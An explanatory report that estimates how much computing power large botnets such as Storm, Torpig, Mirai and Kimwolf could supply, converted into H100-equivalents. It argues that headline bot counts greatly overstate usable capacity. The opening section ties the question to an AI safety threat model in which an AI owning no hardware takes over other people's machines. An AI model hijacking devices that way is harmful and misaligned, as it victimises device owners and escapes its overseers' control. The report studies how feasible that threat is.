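# The computing power of the largest botnets compared with AI training clusters

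## How can a botnet's computing power be added up?

A botnet is a network of infected devices that an operator controls without their owners' consent. Each device, or bot, may be a home computer, server, phone, router or television box. Security companies have reported that the largest botnets contain millions of bots, and since 2007 commentators have compared some of them with supercomputers. The comparison also matters to an argument in AI safety that begins with an AI that owns no hardware and takes over other people's. Testing that argument requires an estimate of how much computing a botnet could do, and a count of infected devices is not enough to produce one.

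Some devices become bots through an attack, and others ship with malware already installed. Torpig, a botnet of Windows PCs, spread through hacked web pages that attacked the visitor's browser. *Analysis of a Botnet Takeover* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2011) reports that malware hidden in the PC's startup code then contacted the operators' server every two hours for updates and new modules, and the Torpig module uploaded stolen data every 20 minutes. In November 2026, Google and other investigators concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had shipped more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes with malware on them, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026).

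### What operators want from the machines

Very little of the work done by the malware on Videostrong's TV boxes needed a fast processor, and the same was true of Popa, another botnet of TV boxes. Videostrong's malware made money by offering the owners' internet addresses to residential proxy services, which route customers' traffic through home connections so that it looks like an ordinary household's. It also committed advertising fraud. Popa had an even narrower purpose. Krebs on Security's *‘Popa’ Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm* (2026) reported that its software registered the device, held an encrypted connection open and relayed traffic on demand.

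Other operators want bandwidth, which they use to flood a website until it stops responding, or they want data. In the ten days that Stone-Gross and colleagues controlled Torpig, its bots sent in login details for 8,310 accounts at 410 financial institutions. At the black-market prices of the time, the stolen data was worth between $83,000 and $8.3 million.

The main exception is cryptocurrency mining, which turns processor time directly into money. According to *BOTCOIN* (Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2017), a bot's unique address earns money through spam and click fraud, while its processor earns money through mining. Mining has often earned little. The Register (2014) reported a security company's calculation that a hypothetical botnet of 10,000 devices would make a profit of $11,000 without Bitcoin mining and $11,007.61 with it. Even the extra $7.61 assumed a rate of losing bots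 that the company called unrealistic. Mining became more attractive when the price of Monero, which ordinary processors can mine, passed $400 in early 2018. But an operator who rents out addresses gains nothing from better hardware, so a botnet can grow very large while consisting of very weak machines.

### FLOP/s, precision and the H100-equivalent

Computing power for AI is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. AI developers have moved from 32 bits per number to 8 or even 4, so a FLOP/s figure without a stated precision can be misleading by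 a factor of several.

Manufacturers advertise a chip's peak throughput, which is the rate it would reach if its circuits were never idle. The Nvidia H100, a data-center chip released in 2022, has 528 units for multiplying matrices. Each performs 1,024 operations per clock cycle at 16-bit precision, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these numbers gives about 989 trillion FLOP/s, as the reference page *peak FLOPS* shows. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion because it assumes "sparsity", in which two of every four values are zero and the chip skips them. Most AI work cannot use sparsity, so the lower, "dense" figure is the fair one to use. Every comparison that follows rounds this figure up slightly and counts one H100-equivalent as 10^15 dense FLOP/s at 16-bit precision.

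Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines an H100-equivalent slightly differently. It divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, on the grounds that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. An H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so any chip with the same ratio gets the same score under either definition. Each H100-equivalent in Epoch's cluster totals therefore represents about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

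*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also measures clusters by their 16-bit speed. The 16-bit rule suits home hardware better than an 8-bit one would, because many older home processors have no fast 8-bit mode. Some have no fast 16-bit mode either, so their 32-bit speed has to be used instead. If anything, the rule favors botnets, because a cluster that trains at 8 bits can reach up to twice its 16-bit speed.

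Effective throughput is what a real program gets out of the hardware, and it is always lower than the peak. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that applications may be unable to use the specifications customers pay for. Memory is a common reason, because a chip performs no FLOPs while it waits for data. An H100 can hold 80 gigabytes of data near its processor (its memory capacity) and move 3.35 terabytes per second to its arithmetic units (its memory bandwidth).

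### The same machines on different work

The easiest work for scattered computers consists of many small, independent tasks, such as guessing passwords or mining cryptocurrency. Volunteer computing projects such as Folding@home, whose participants donate their computers' spare time, divide scientific calculations in a similar way. Each machine receives a task, works alone and sends back a short answer. If a machine drops out halfway, the operator loses one task. For work like this, adding up the FLOP/s of all the machines gives a reasonable first estimate.

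Training a large AI model is much more demanding. It repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights, the stored numbers that determine the model's behavior. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule for the computation required: about two operations per weight to run one item of data forward through the model, tripled to include the adjustment. For a language model, the items are tokens, or word fragments. Training a model of 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take a single H100 nearly two years at its theoretical peak.

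Splitting that job among many machines shortens it only if they can keep their copies of the model synchronized. In the simplest scheme, every machine sends out an update as large as the model after each round. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the update for a model with 10 billion weights is 20 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would take more than two hours to send one update. The links between H100s in one server carry 900 gigabytes per second.

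Inference, or running a trained model, takes far fewer operations than training but needs a lot of memory. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that the weights should at minimum fit in the graphics processor's own memory, because fetching them from elsewhere is usually too slow to be practical. A TV box with 2 gigabytes of memory could hold at most a billion 16-bit weights, and only if it held nothing else. A million such boxes could each run a tiny model, but to run a big one together, they would have to pass intermediate results over the internet.

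Memory bandwidth matters even when the model fits in memory. A model of 40 billion weights exactly fills an H100's 80 gigabytes. To produce one token, the chip has to read all the weights, which takes about 24 milliseconds. The arithmetic, 80 billion operations, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at peak speed. Data centers use much of the idle computing capacity by answering many users with each reading of the weights. Epoch AI now rates chips for inference on memory and chip-to-chip links as well as FLOP/s, and the choice of measure changes the result. Its *AI chips* page reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6-fold.

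### From a headline to usable FLOP/s

An estimate of a botnet's computing power is a product of six numbers:

*Usable FLOP/s = reported size × real machines per unit counted × share online × share of each machine that the operator can take × FLOP/s per machine × efficiency on the task*

A botnet's reported size is the number given in the headline. It may be a count of devices but is often a count of internet addresses, and it may cover an hour or several years. A botnet's cumulative infections are the total number of devices ever seen in it.

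The next factor converts that count of addresses into a number of machines. Internet providers keep giving customers new addresses, so one bot can be counted many times. Torpig's bots contacted the researchers from 1,247,642 addresses in ten days, but there were only 182,914 bots, or about 0.15 per address. One PC changed its address 694 times. Counting addresses can also undercount bots, because several infected machines behind one home router share an address.

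The next correction is for the share of bots online. The concurrent population, the number of bots that the operator can reach at one moment, averaged 48,532 for Torpig, about 27% of the machines seen over the ten days. Together with the previous correction, this leaves one usable PC for every 26 addresses. A larger share of TV boxes is online, since people seldom switch them off. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) describes Popa's bots, at least two million of them, as always-on.

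A botnet operator who wants to keep a machine cannot use all of its computing power, because full load slows the computer and raises the electricity bill, and both give the owner a reason to look for the cause. The security company NSFOCUS reports in its *Botnet Trend Report-12* that mining malware stays hidden by limiting its processor use to between 30% and 40%. This figure covers only mining, and an operator in a hurry who did not mind losing bots could use more.

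The average FLOP/s per machine depends heavily on how many bots have a discrete GPU, a separate graphics processor with its own memory. Suppose that 5% of a botnet's machines are gaming PCs with discrete GPUs that can do 10^13 FLOP/s, and the rest can do 10^11. The average is then about 6 × 10^11, and the GPUs supply more than four fifths of the total. Bot counts often don't show what share of the machines have such GPUs. For example, the header that each Torpig bot sent to its server included the operating system, language settings and address, but not the processor.

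Efficiency on the task accounts for the remaining losses between peak and effective throughput, including those from slow networks and machines that drop out mid-job. It can be fairly high for independent tasks and close to zero for training a large model over home connections, so a botnet's effective computing power depends on the job.

### Ten million machines, worked through

If a headline reports a botnet of ten million, a reader who assumes these are gaming PCs running at 10^13 FLOP/s each would calculate a total of 10^20 FLOP/s, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. The example below instead assumes that the ten million are IP addresses and that most of the machines are ordinary. All its values are invented.

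| Factor | Value | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reported size | 10,000,000 addresses | 10,000,000 addresses |
| Real machines per address | 0.2 | 2,000,000 machines |
| Share online | 0.25 | 500,000 machines |
| Share of each machine taken | 0.4 | the equivalent of 200,000 whole machines |
| FLOP/s per machine | 10^11 | 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Efficiency on the task | 0.1 | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s |

The result equals the peak computing power of two H100s, or one fifty-thousandth of the reader's figure. None of the corrections is extreme. Weaker hardware accounts for a factor of 100, inefficiency for a factor of 10, and the other three corrections together for the remaining factor of 50.

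A botnet and data-center chips should be compared using the same measure, either peak or effective throughput. Comparing the last row with two H100s slightly understates the botnet's computing power, because it uses the H100s' peak throughput, which they also fall short of in practice. If an H100 reaches 40% of its peak on the same task, the botnet matches the throughput of five H100s.

The reliability of such a result depends on its least certain factors. The two population factors are the best measured, at least where researchers have taken over a botnet's servers or tracked its addresses closely. Böck, Levin and colleagues attach confidence intervals to their counts in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*. The share of each machine is less well measured, but it cannot exceed one and is unlikely to be tiny. FLOP/s per machine is usually based on an informed guess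 about what kind of device the malware infects. Efficiency is the least certain factor for AI work, since nobody has published a measurement of a botnet training a large model.

The estimate is a product, so errors in its factors multiply. Suppose each population factor in the example is right to within a factor of 1.5, the share taken to within 2, and the last two factors to within 10 each. If every error were in the same direction, the answer would be wrong by a factor of 450. Independent errors partly cancel, and combining them in the standard way (the square root of the summed squares of their logarithms) gives an uncertainty of about a factor of 30 in either direction. The botnet in the table could then have between less than a tenth of an H100-equivalent and about 60.

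Real errors are not fully independent, either. TV boxes are very slow but nearly always on, while gaming PCs are fast but spend much of the day switched off or in use. An estimate that combines the boxes' uptime with the PCs' processing speed will be too high, so each kind of device needs its own calculation.

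## Was the Storm botnet of 2007 more powerful than the top supercomputers?

Storm, a botnet of Windows PCs, spread by email from the start of 2007 and prompted a widely repeated comparison to a supercomputer. Victims opened an attachment or followed a link in a spam message, and their PCs then sent more spam or helped flood websites with traffic.

Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, popularized the comparison in *World's most powerful supercomputer goes online* (2007), which he posted to a cryptography mailing list on August 31. He used other people's estimates that Storm had between 1 and 10 million PCs, and based their hardware on a survey by Valve, the company that runs the Steam game store. The typical user in the survey had a single-core processor running at 2.3 to 3.3 GHz and about a gigabyte of memory, so Gutmann treated Storm as 1 to 10 million Pentium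 4 processors at 2.8 GHz, with a total of 1 to 10 petabytes of memory.

Gutmann compared these totals with BlueGene/L, a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that ranked first in TOP500's *June 2007* (2007), one of the twice-yearly rankings of the world's 500 fastest computers. BlueGene/L had 131,072 processor cores and 32 terabytes of memory. Gutmann concluded that Storm had better hardware resources than the top ten combined, and even his low estimate supports this. The top ten had 333,000 cores in total. The nine machines for which he gave memory figures had about 264 terabytes, if two entries in gigabytes were meant to be in terabytes, compared with Storm's 1,000.

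But Gutmann was comparing only hardware, and he ended his post by wondering what Storm would score on LINPACK, the benchmark that decides the TOP500 ranking. Replies came the same day. Florian Weimer (2007) thought it a bit unfair to compare scattered PCs with tightly connected machines. Valdis Kletnieks (2007), who saw the post on another list, expected a poor score because LINPACK needs fast communication between processors. Gutmann conceded that night that a botnet would probably score far below a purpose-built supercomputer. He added that criminals had little use for the linear algebra LINPACK tests, and he stood by his claim about hardware.

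Password guessing would have suited Storm better. Robert Brown (2007) calculated on a mailing list for computer cluster builders that ten million PCs, each trying one password per second, would test nearly a trillion passwords a day.

A week after Gutmann's post, Sharon Gaudin's *Storm Worm Botnet More Powerful Than Top Supercomputers* (2007), a report for InformationWeek, quoted a stronger claim from Matt Sergeant of the email security company MessageLabs. He said that just 2 million of Storm's machines would beat the top 500 supercomputers combined. MessageLabs saw about 2 million computers sending Storm's spam on a given day. Because activity sometimes jumped to five or ten times its usual level, Sergeant suspected that the botnet might have as many as 50 million. Adam Swidler of Postini, another security company, estimated its size at 1 to 2 million and claimed only that it beat BlueGene/L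 in "pure theoretical throughput". Gaudin noted that nobody could offer a detailed comparison because nobody knew how many PCs the botnet had or how fast they were.

### What a million Pentium 4s could do on paper

Neither Gutmann nor Sergeant gave a figure in FLOP/s, but one can be worked out from a TOP500 entry. The list includes a Hewlett-Packard cluster from 2003 with 128 Pentium 4 Xeon chips at 2.8 GHz and a theoretical peak of 716.8 GFLOP/s (billions of FLOP/s). That is 5.6 GFLOP/s per chip, or two operations per clock cycle, at the 64-bit precision that the ranking requires. A million such chips would reach 5.6 PFLOP/s (a PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, or 1,000 TFLOP/s).

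BlueGene/L had a peak of 367 TFLOP/s and scored 280.6 TFLOP/s on LINPACK. About 65,500 PCs would have matched its peak, and a million would have had 15 times as much. Each BlueGene/L core had half the peak speed of a Pentium 4, so Gutmann's count of processors understated Storm's advantage.

Sergeant's claim is harder to check, because TOP500's *Highlights* (2007) gives the 500 machines' combined LINPACK score, 4.92 PFLOP/s, but not their combined peak. The top ten scored 78% of their peak. If the rest did as well, the combined peak was about 6.3 PFLOP/s. The true figure was probably somewhat higher, since many of the lower-ranked machines had slower internal networks and so probably scored a smaller share of their peak. Two million Pentium 4s have a combined peak of 11.2 PFLOP/s, so Sergeant was probably right in terms of peak performance, provided that all 2 million existed and were switched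 on.

The assumed PC could also be too powerful, because Valve surveyed people who play computer games, and they tend to own faster machines than average. Nobody surveyed the owners of infected PCs. But this matters much less than the uncertainty about how many PCs were infected.

### How many PCs were online

Each Storm bot kept a list of other bots, using Overnet, a protocol borrowed from file-sharing software. There was no central server where a researcher could count the bots, but a researcher could join the network, request each computer's list, and query the computers on it in turn until no new ones appeared.

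Brandon Enright, a security analyst at the University of California, San Diego, began crawling Storm in this way in the summer of 2007. According to Robert McMillan's *Storm Worm Now Just a Squall* (2007), Enright found that in July Storm had infected about 1.5 million PCs, of which about 200,000 were reachable at any given time. By October those figures had fallen to 160,000 and 20,000. Enright guessed that Storm had infected 15 million PCs over nine months, but their owners had since cleaned up most of them. In *fyi* (2007), a mailing-list post, he wrote that Storm was nowhere near Sergeant's figure of 50 million "and never was".

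A German and French team did similar work that winter. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) describes a crawler that could list every computer on the network in 20 to 40 seconds. Few machines change their address in that time, so each crawl nearly counted the computers online at once. The team could only set bounds on the number of bots on Overnet, because ordinary file sharers used it too. Between 45,000 and 80,000 computers were online there at once, but only 5,000 to 6,000 a day published files that marked them as Storm bots, and not every bot published any.

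In October 2007 Storm's operators began moving to their own encrypted network, where the team did not have to separate bots from file sharers. The team crawled this network every half hour from December to early February and found between 5,000 and 40,000 bots online at a time, with a sharp rise after a wave of infections around Christmas. Counts over longer periods were far larger. In October alone, the crawler recorded nearly 1.8 million addresses on Overnet.

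Some of the apparent bots on Storm's network were other researchers' computers. In *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, Kanich, Levchenko, Enright and colleagues found that a day's count of ID numbers would suggest over 900,000 bots, and a day's count of addresses over 300,000, but the real number was probably below 40,000. Each bot picked its own ID at random, but a programming mistake limited Storm's random number generator to 32,767 different IDs, so the team could tell that any computer with another ID was not a bot.

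This test exposed seven other parties on the network, including one in Germany that flooded it with thousands of fake addresses. The team's own crawler chose a new random ID for every message, so over time anyone counting IDs would have mistaken it for millions of bots. Enright, Voelker and colleagues repeat a conference joke in *Storm* that the botnet would eventually shrink to a handful of real bots, with an army of researchers still competing to measure them.

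The July 2007 figure of 200,000 may be too high because Storm still shared Overnet with file sharers, who could have been counted as bots. One of Kanich and colleagues' early filters labeled 94% of the computers as Storm bots, but a check against the list of possible Storm IDs showed that the true share was 35%. If the July count had the same error, the number online would fall to about 75,000.

Microsoft's figures provide a check on the botnet's size that does not depend on crawling. In September 2007 the company added Storm to its malware removal tool, which ran on more than 350 million PCs. The tool removed Storm from about 91,000 machines within a day, and an outside researcher saw the botnet's capacity for attacks drop by about a fifth. From these figures, Microsoft's *Storm Drain* estimated that the active botnet had included almost half a million machines. Gutmann objected in *fyi*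 (2007) that the tool reached only PCs with automatic updates, which were the least likely to be infected. This is a good reason not to treat the number of machines cleaned as the size of the botnet, but it matters less for an estimate that divides that number by the share of the botnet that disappeared.

Even with half a million PCs infected, far fewer would have been online at once. Enright could reach roughly one infected PC in eight in both July and October. At that share, about 60,000 would have been online in early September, which is between his figures for the two months.

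The table repeats the earlier calculation with each of these numbers, at 5.6 GFLOP/s per PC.

| PCs | Where the number comes from | Peak, TFLOP/s | Multiple of BlueGene/L's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000,000 | Sergeant's suspicion | 280,000 | 763 |
| 10,000,000 | Gutmann's high estimate | 56,000 | 153 |
| 2,000,000 | Spam senders seen in a day | 11,200 | 31 |
| 1,000,000 | Gutmann's low estimate | 5,600 | 15 |
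| 200,000 | Online in July 2007 (Enright) | 1,120 | 3.1 |
| 60,000 | Online in early September 2007 (from Microsoft's estimate) | 336 | 0.9 |
| 40,000 | Highest count on the encrypted network, winter 2007–08 | 224 | 0.6 |
| 20,000 | Online in October 2007 (Enright) | 112 | 0.3 |

Storm therefore probably had more raw processing power than BlueGene/L in July 2007, about three times as much, or only slightly more if the count was inflated. By the end of August, when Gutmann wrote, the two may have been about equal. Matching the 500 supercomputers combined would have taken about a million PCs online at once, and Storm never came close. In October, insideHPC's *the storm has passed* (2007) recalled that people had "arguably" called Storm a 4-petaflop supercomputer. Reaching 4 PFLOP/s would have taken some 700,000 PCs online, more than three times Enright's highest figure.

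These totals also assume that the operators could use each PC's full computing power. If they had used only 40%, to avoid being noticed, Storm would have had about 450 TFLOP/s in July and 130 in early September.

### Why LINPACK defeats a scattered network

LINPACK measures how fast a computer solves a large system of linear equations in which every unknown can appear in every equation. Solving a system with n unknowns takes about ⅔n³ operations, according to TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, and the score is that number divided by the running time.

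The method, a version of the one taught in school, subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to eliminate an unknown, then repeats this for each remaining unknown. In a supercomputer, each processor holds part of the table of coefficients. At every step, the processors must find the equation with the largest coefficient for the current unknown and share it before they can update their own parts. Each step needs results from the previous one, so a slow connection delays all the processors.

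Even inside a machine room, the network clearly affects performance. The Hewlett-Packard cluster of 128 Pentium 4 Xeons used Myrinet, a specialized fast network, and scored 511 GFLOP/s, or 71% of its peak. TOP500 lists another cluster, at Hong Kong Baptist University, with the same number and type of chips but ordinary gigabit Ethernet. It scored 383.2 GFLOP/s, or 53% of its peak.

Home connections are far slower than that. Suppose that 200,000 Storm PCs, each with a gigabyte of memory, ran LINPACK and filled 80% of that memory, the rule of thumb in TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They could solve a system with about 4.5 million unknowns (n). The 6 × 10^19 operations would take 15 hours at peak speed. But with the table of coefficients divided among the PCs in a roughly square grid, each PC would have to receive and pass on about n²/√200,000 numbers, or 360 gigabytes. At an assumed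 upload speed of 1 megabit per second, that would take 33 days. The score would be about 21 TFLOP/s, 2% of the peak, before counting the time PCs spent waiting for each other's messages.

A score of 21 TFLOP/s would still have ranked in the top 50 in June 2007. But the operators would have needed all 200,000 PCs to stay on for a month to achieve it, and Holz and colleagues saw the number of bots online rise and fall every day.

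An experiment in April 2004 showed that one failed PC can stop a calculation spread across hundreds. The University of San Francisco invited people to bring their PCs to a gym and form a temporary supercomputer. More than 700 PCs arrived, according to FlashMob Computing's *Welcome to FlashMobComputing.org* (2004), and the organizers wired them to a single network switch. A LINPACK run on 256 of them reached 180 GFLOP/s, then stopped three quarters of the way through because one PC failed. The best complete run used 150 PCs and scored 77 GFLOP/s, or about half a GFLOP/s each. On its own, a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4 scored between 1.6 and 1.8 GFLOP/s with the project's software, according to FlashMob Computing's *FlashMob Scoreboard* (2004). Older PCs account for some of that gap, but unlike a botnet's machines, these were all in one room, with their owners' consent and technicians on hand.

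### Storm in H100s

The Pentium 4 has no fast 16-bit mode, so the conversion to H100-equivalents uses its 32-bit speed: four operations per cycle, twice as many as at 64 bits. For Gutmann's high estimate of ten million PCs, the steps are:

*2.8 × 10^9 cycles per second × 4 operations = 1.12 × 10^10 FLOP/s per PC*

*1.12 × 10^10 FLOP/s × 10,000,000 PCs = 1.12 × 10^17 FLOP/s*

*1.12 × 10^17 ÷ 10^15 = 112 H100-equivalents*

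Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, so the largest botnet that Gutmann considered would equal 14 servers. Sergeant's 50 million PCs would equal 560 H100s. The 200,000 PCs that Enright found online in July 2007 would equal 2.2 H100s, and the 20,000 left in October would equal less than a quarter of one. Gutmann did not count graphics cards, and including the good ones would raise these figures somewhat.

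Storm compares better with modern AI hardware in memory than in processing power. At one gigabyte each, its 200,000 PCs had as much memory in total as 2,500 H100s, but that memory was divided among machines linked by home internet connections.

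## How many machines did the largest botnets control at one time?

When US authorities announced the takedown of the 911 S5 botnet in May 2024, FBI director Christopher Wray called it "likely the world's largest botnet ever". His claim rested on the 19 million IP addresses that its infected computers, mostly home Windows PCs, had used over more than a decade. The operator rented out the PCs' internet connections, and according to SC Magazine, customers could choose from at least 200,000 addresses at a time. Only this smaller number, about 1% of the total, is useful for estimating computing power.

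For most of the largest botnets, nobody has published how many machines they controlled at one time. The number has to be estimated from the few botnets that researchers have measured well, of which Torpig is the best measured.

### Torpig, counted machine by machine

Torpig's bots had no fixed server to report to. Each bot calculated a domain name from the current date, then tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz until a server gave a valid reply. All the bots calculated the same names, so anyone who worked out the method could predict them weeks ahead. The operators had not registered all the names in advance, so Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues registered the .com and .net names for three weeks starting on January 25, 2009 (*Your Botnet is My Botnet*, 2009). The bots accepted the team's server as their own, and the team had it send only acknowledgments, to avoid changing anything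 on the victims' PCs. After ten days the operators sent out a new version of Torpig that calculated different names, and the team lost control.

Each bot sent an ID derived from the model and serial numbers of the PC's hard disk, so the ID stayed the same when the PC's IP address changed. The team saw 180,835 different IDs. In 2,079 cases, bots with the same ID reported different operating systems, languages or versions of Torpig, so the team counted them as separate machines. It then removed 40 virtual machines, probably run by other researchers, and 74 machines that had sent requests no real bot would send. That left 182,800 PCs, compared with more than 1.2 million IP addresses.

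This error grew the longer the team counted. Bots reported every 20 minutes, and few changed address within an hour, so an hourly count of addresses was only 1.3% higher than the count of IDs. Over a day the gap was 36.5%, and over the full ten days there were nearly seven addresses per machine. The team saw about 4,690 new addresses an hour throughout, although more than three quarters of the bots had appeared within the first 48 hours. A count of addresses over several years, as with 911 S5, could therefore be far too high.

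The error also varied by country. Italy had the most addresses (383,077), more than twice as many as the United States (158,209), but the United States had more infected PCs (54,627, compared with Italy's 46,508). German PCs used an average of 13 addresses each and American ones about three, because German internet providers reassigned addresses more often. So no single correction factor would work for a botnet whose location is unknown.

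Shared addresses cause the opposite error, an undercount. Almost 79% of Torpig's PCs were behind a router, firewall or similar device that gave them a private address. One group of 9,336 of these bots shared 2,753 public addresses, so counting addresses would have missed more than two thirds of them. For Torpig as a whole, changing addresses distorted the count much more than shared ones did, but a botnet that mostly infected offices or schools could be larger than its address count.

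On average, about 48,500 Torpig bots were online at once. The number peaked each day at more than 70,000 around 9 a.m. Pacific time, when it was noon in New York and early evening in Germany and Italy. It was lowest around 9 p.m. Pacific time, when most people in those places had switched off their PCs. Even at the daily peak, more than 60% of the machines seen during the ten days were not online.

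### Footprint and live population

In *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)* (2007), Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues argued that researchers disagreed about botnet sizes partly because they were measuring different things. They distinguished a botnet's footprint, the total number of machines infected over time, from its live population, the number connected at the same time. They regarded the live population as the measure of what a botnet could do, since only bots connected to the operator's command channel can carry out an order.

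One study examined botnets run through chat servers, where each bot logged in under a nickname. In a section titled *Large Botnets May Not Be So Big After All*, the study reports footprints (all the machines infected over time) of more than 100,000, but live populations (the machines connected at once) of usually a few thousand. The live populations were smaller partly because bots came and went quickly, and partly because the operator's chat server could hold only so many connections, however many PCs were infected. Nicknames were even worse than addresses for counting bots. Some botnets exceeded 450,000 by nickname, while the largest address counts were around 100,000.

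Dagon, Zou and Lee (2006), in *Modeling Botnet Propagation Using Time Zones*, measured the daily cycle across about 50 botnets. They persuaded domain name operators to redirect each botnet's traffic to their own server, which kept the connections open so that fewer bots would drop off and return under new addresses. Most of the botnets had between a few hundred and tens of thousands of victims, and one had more than 350,000, a record at the time. Activity in each region fell at night, and Dagon and colleagues put this into a standard model of how epidemics spread:

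*dI/dt = β α(t)² I (N − I − R) − γ α(t) I*

Here I is the number of infected computers in a time zone, N the number initially vulnerable and R the number since cleaned or lost. The constants β and γ set the speeds of infection and cleanup. The new element is α(t), the share of computers switched on at time t. It is squared in the first term because both the attacker's bot and its next victim must be on for an infection to happen. It appears once in the second term because owners mostly clean computers that are on. If half the computers are off, infection slows to a quarter of its full speed and cleanup to half.

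The live population in one time zone is α(t) × I, and a botnet's total is the sum over all zones. Suppose that 60% of infected PCs are on during the day and 20% at night. If they are all in one country, the operator has three times as many machines at noon as at midnight. If they are split evenly between opposite sides of the world, 40% are on at any hour. Spreading a botnet around the world therefore keeps the number of live machines steadier but lowers its peak.

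### The largest botnets, with what was counted

The table lists the botnets with the largest reported sizes, except Storm. "None" in the last column means there is no usable count of machines online at once.

| Botnet and date | Devices | Headline number | What was counted | Who counted | Best concurrent figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, 2009 | Windows PCs | 1 to 10 million | IP addresses | Several research groups | None |
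| Mariposa, 2009 | Windows PCs | Nearly 13 million | IP addresses | Panda Security and partners | None |
| BredoLab, 2010 | Windows PCs | 30 million | Cumulative infections | Dutch police | None |
| ZeroAccess, 2013 | Windows PCs | 1.9 million | Computers seen in a day | Symantec | None |
| Mirai, 2016 | Routers, cameras, video recorders | 600,000 | Devices scanning at the start of an hour | Antonakakis and colleagues | 600,000, split among several operators |
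| 911 S5, to 2022 | Windows PCs | 19 million | IP addresses over its life | US authorities | About 200,000 |
| BadBox 2.0, 2025 | TV boxes and other Android devices | Over 1 million, later over 10 million | Devices | HUMAN Security, then Google | None |
| Kimwolf, 2025 | TV boxes | About 2 million | Devices, estimated partly from addresses | QiAnXin XLab and Synthient | None; 1.83 million addresses in one day |
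| Asocks, May 2026 | Computers, phones, routers, cameras | At least 17 million | "Infected devices" | Dutch authorities | None |
| NetNut, July 2026 | Mainly TV boxes | At least 2 million | Devices, estimated | Google | None |
| Sality, August 2026 | Windows PCs | Up to 1 million at peak; 11 million over its life | Machines; IP addresses | Europol | None; about 15,000 infected at takedown |
| XCPE, November 2026 | TV boxes | 1.3 million | Devices | Google | None |

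Conficker's range comes from a remark by Stone-Gross and colleagues, who thought many such counts were too high. BredoLab's 30 million is the largest number in the table, but it includes every infection since the botnet began. The ZeroAccess figure is the best for the older PC botnets because it covers a single day, although a PC that was on only in the morning counts as much as one that ran all day.

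Mirai, which attacked websites by flooding them with traffic, has the only large hourly count. It looked for new victims by contacting addresses at random, and some of its messages reached a block of 4.7 million unused addresses that researchers were monitoring. A quirk in the malware's code made these messages recognizable. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports that 200,000 to 300,000 devices were sending them at the start of each hour in September 2016, with a brief peak of 600,000 at the end of November and about 100,000 by late February 2017. Over the whole study, Mirai's messages came from 55.4 million addresses, so using that total as the botnet's size would overstate even its peak by a factor of more than 90.

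But no single person controlled all 600,000 devices. Mirai's author published its code on September 30, 2016, and competing groups began running their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure. The original operator probably controlled most of the 200,000 to 300,000 devices seen in September, before the code was public. About 158,800 addresses took part in a one-minute flood of traffic on September 25, which provides a direct check on that estimate.

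Kimwolf, which infected Android TV boxes, was much larger, and a single group ran it. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese security company QiAnXin XLab, describes how the company took over one of the botnet's control domains at the start of December 2025. About 1.36 million addresses contacted the company's server on December 3, 1.83 million on December 4 and 1.5 million on December 5. Over the three days, 2.7 million different addresses contacted it. The company warned that this was not the number of devices, but estimated that the true number was above 1.8 million because only some of the bots contacted its server. On December 4, the peak day, somebody else shut down several of Kimwolf's other control servers, and their bots looked for a new one.

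*A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, a report by Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, similarly estimates around 2 million devices, but Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week, or six per device. Neither company counted how many boxes were online at once. QiAnXin XLab notes that the boxes are spread across many time zones, and that some owners turn them off at night or leave them unused during holidays. About 450,000 addresses took part in one attack on November 23, but the operators may not have used every box they had, so this is only a minimum for the number online at that moment.

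### Why the headline numbers run high

The most common mistake is to report addresses as machines, or a lifetime total as a current one. A recent example is Sality, a botnet of Windows PCs first seen in 2003. Europol linked more than 11 million unique addresses to Sality to date and put its peak at up to a million infected machines, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026). On the same day, Kapko (2026) wrote in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices. CircleID pointed out that Europol's figures described Sality's historical reach. CrowdStrike, which led the technical work, put the botnet at just over 15,000 infected machines when the takedown began on August 31 (*Peer Pressure*, 2026).

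The people who publish these numbers also have reasons to prefer large ones. A police force looks more effective if it shuts down the world's largest botnet than if it shuts down a medium-sized one, and a large number brings more attention to a security company's products. Academics have an incentive too. A practitioner writing on CircleID joked that funding for botnet research had come to be based on counting bots. These incentives don't prove that any particular figure is wrong. Europol correctly described its figure as a count of addresses, and Synthient's founder told Krebs on Security that Google's figure of 1.3 million for XCPE was "highly conservative". But because of the incentives, an announcement deserves less trust if it doesn't explain its counting method.

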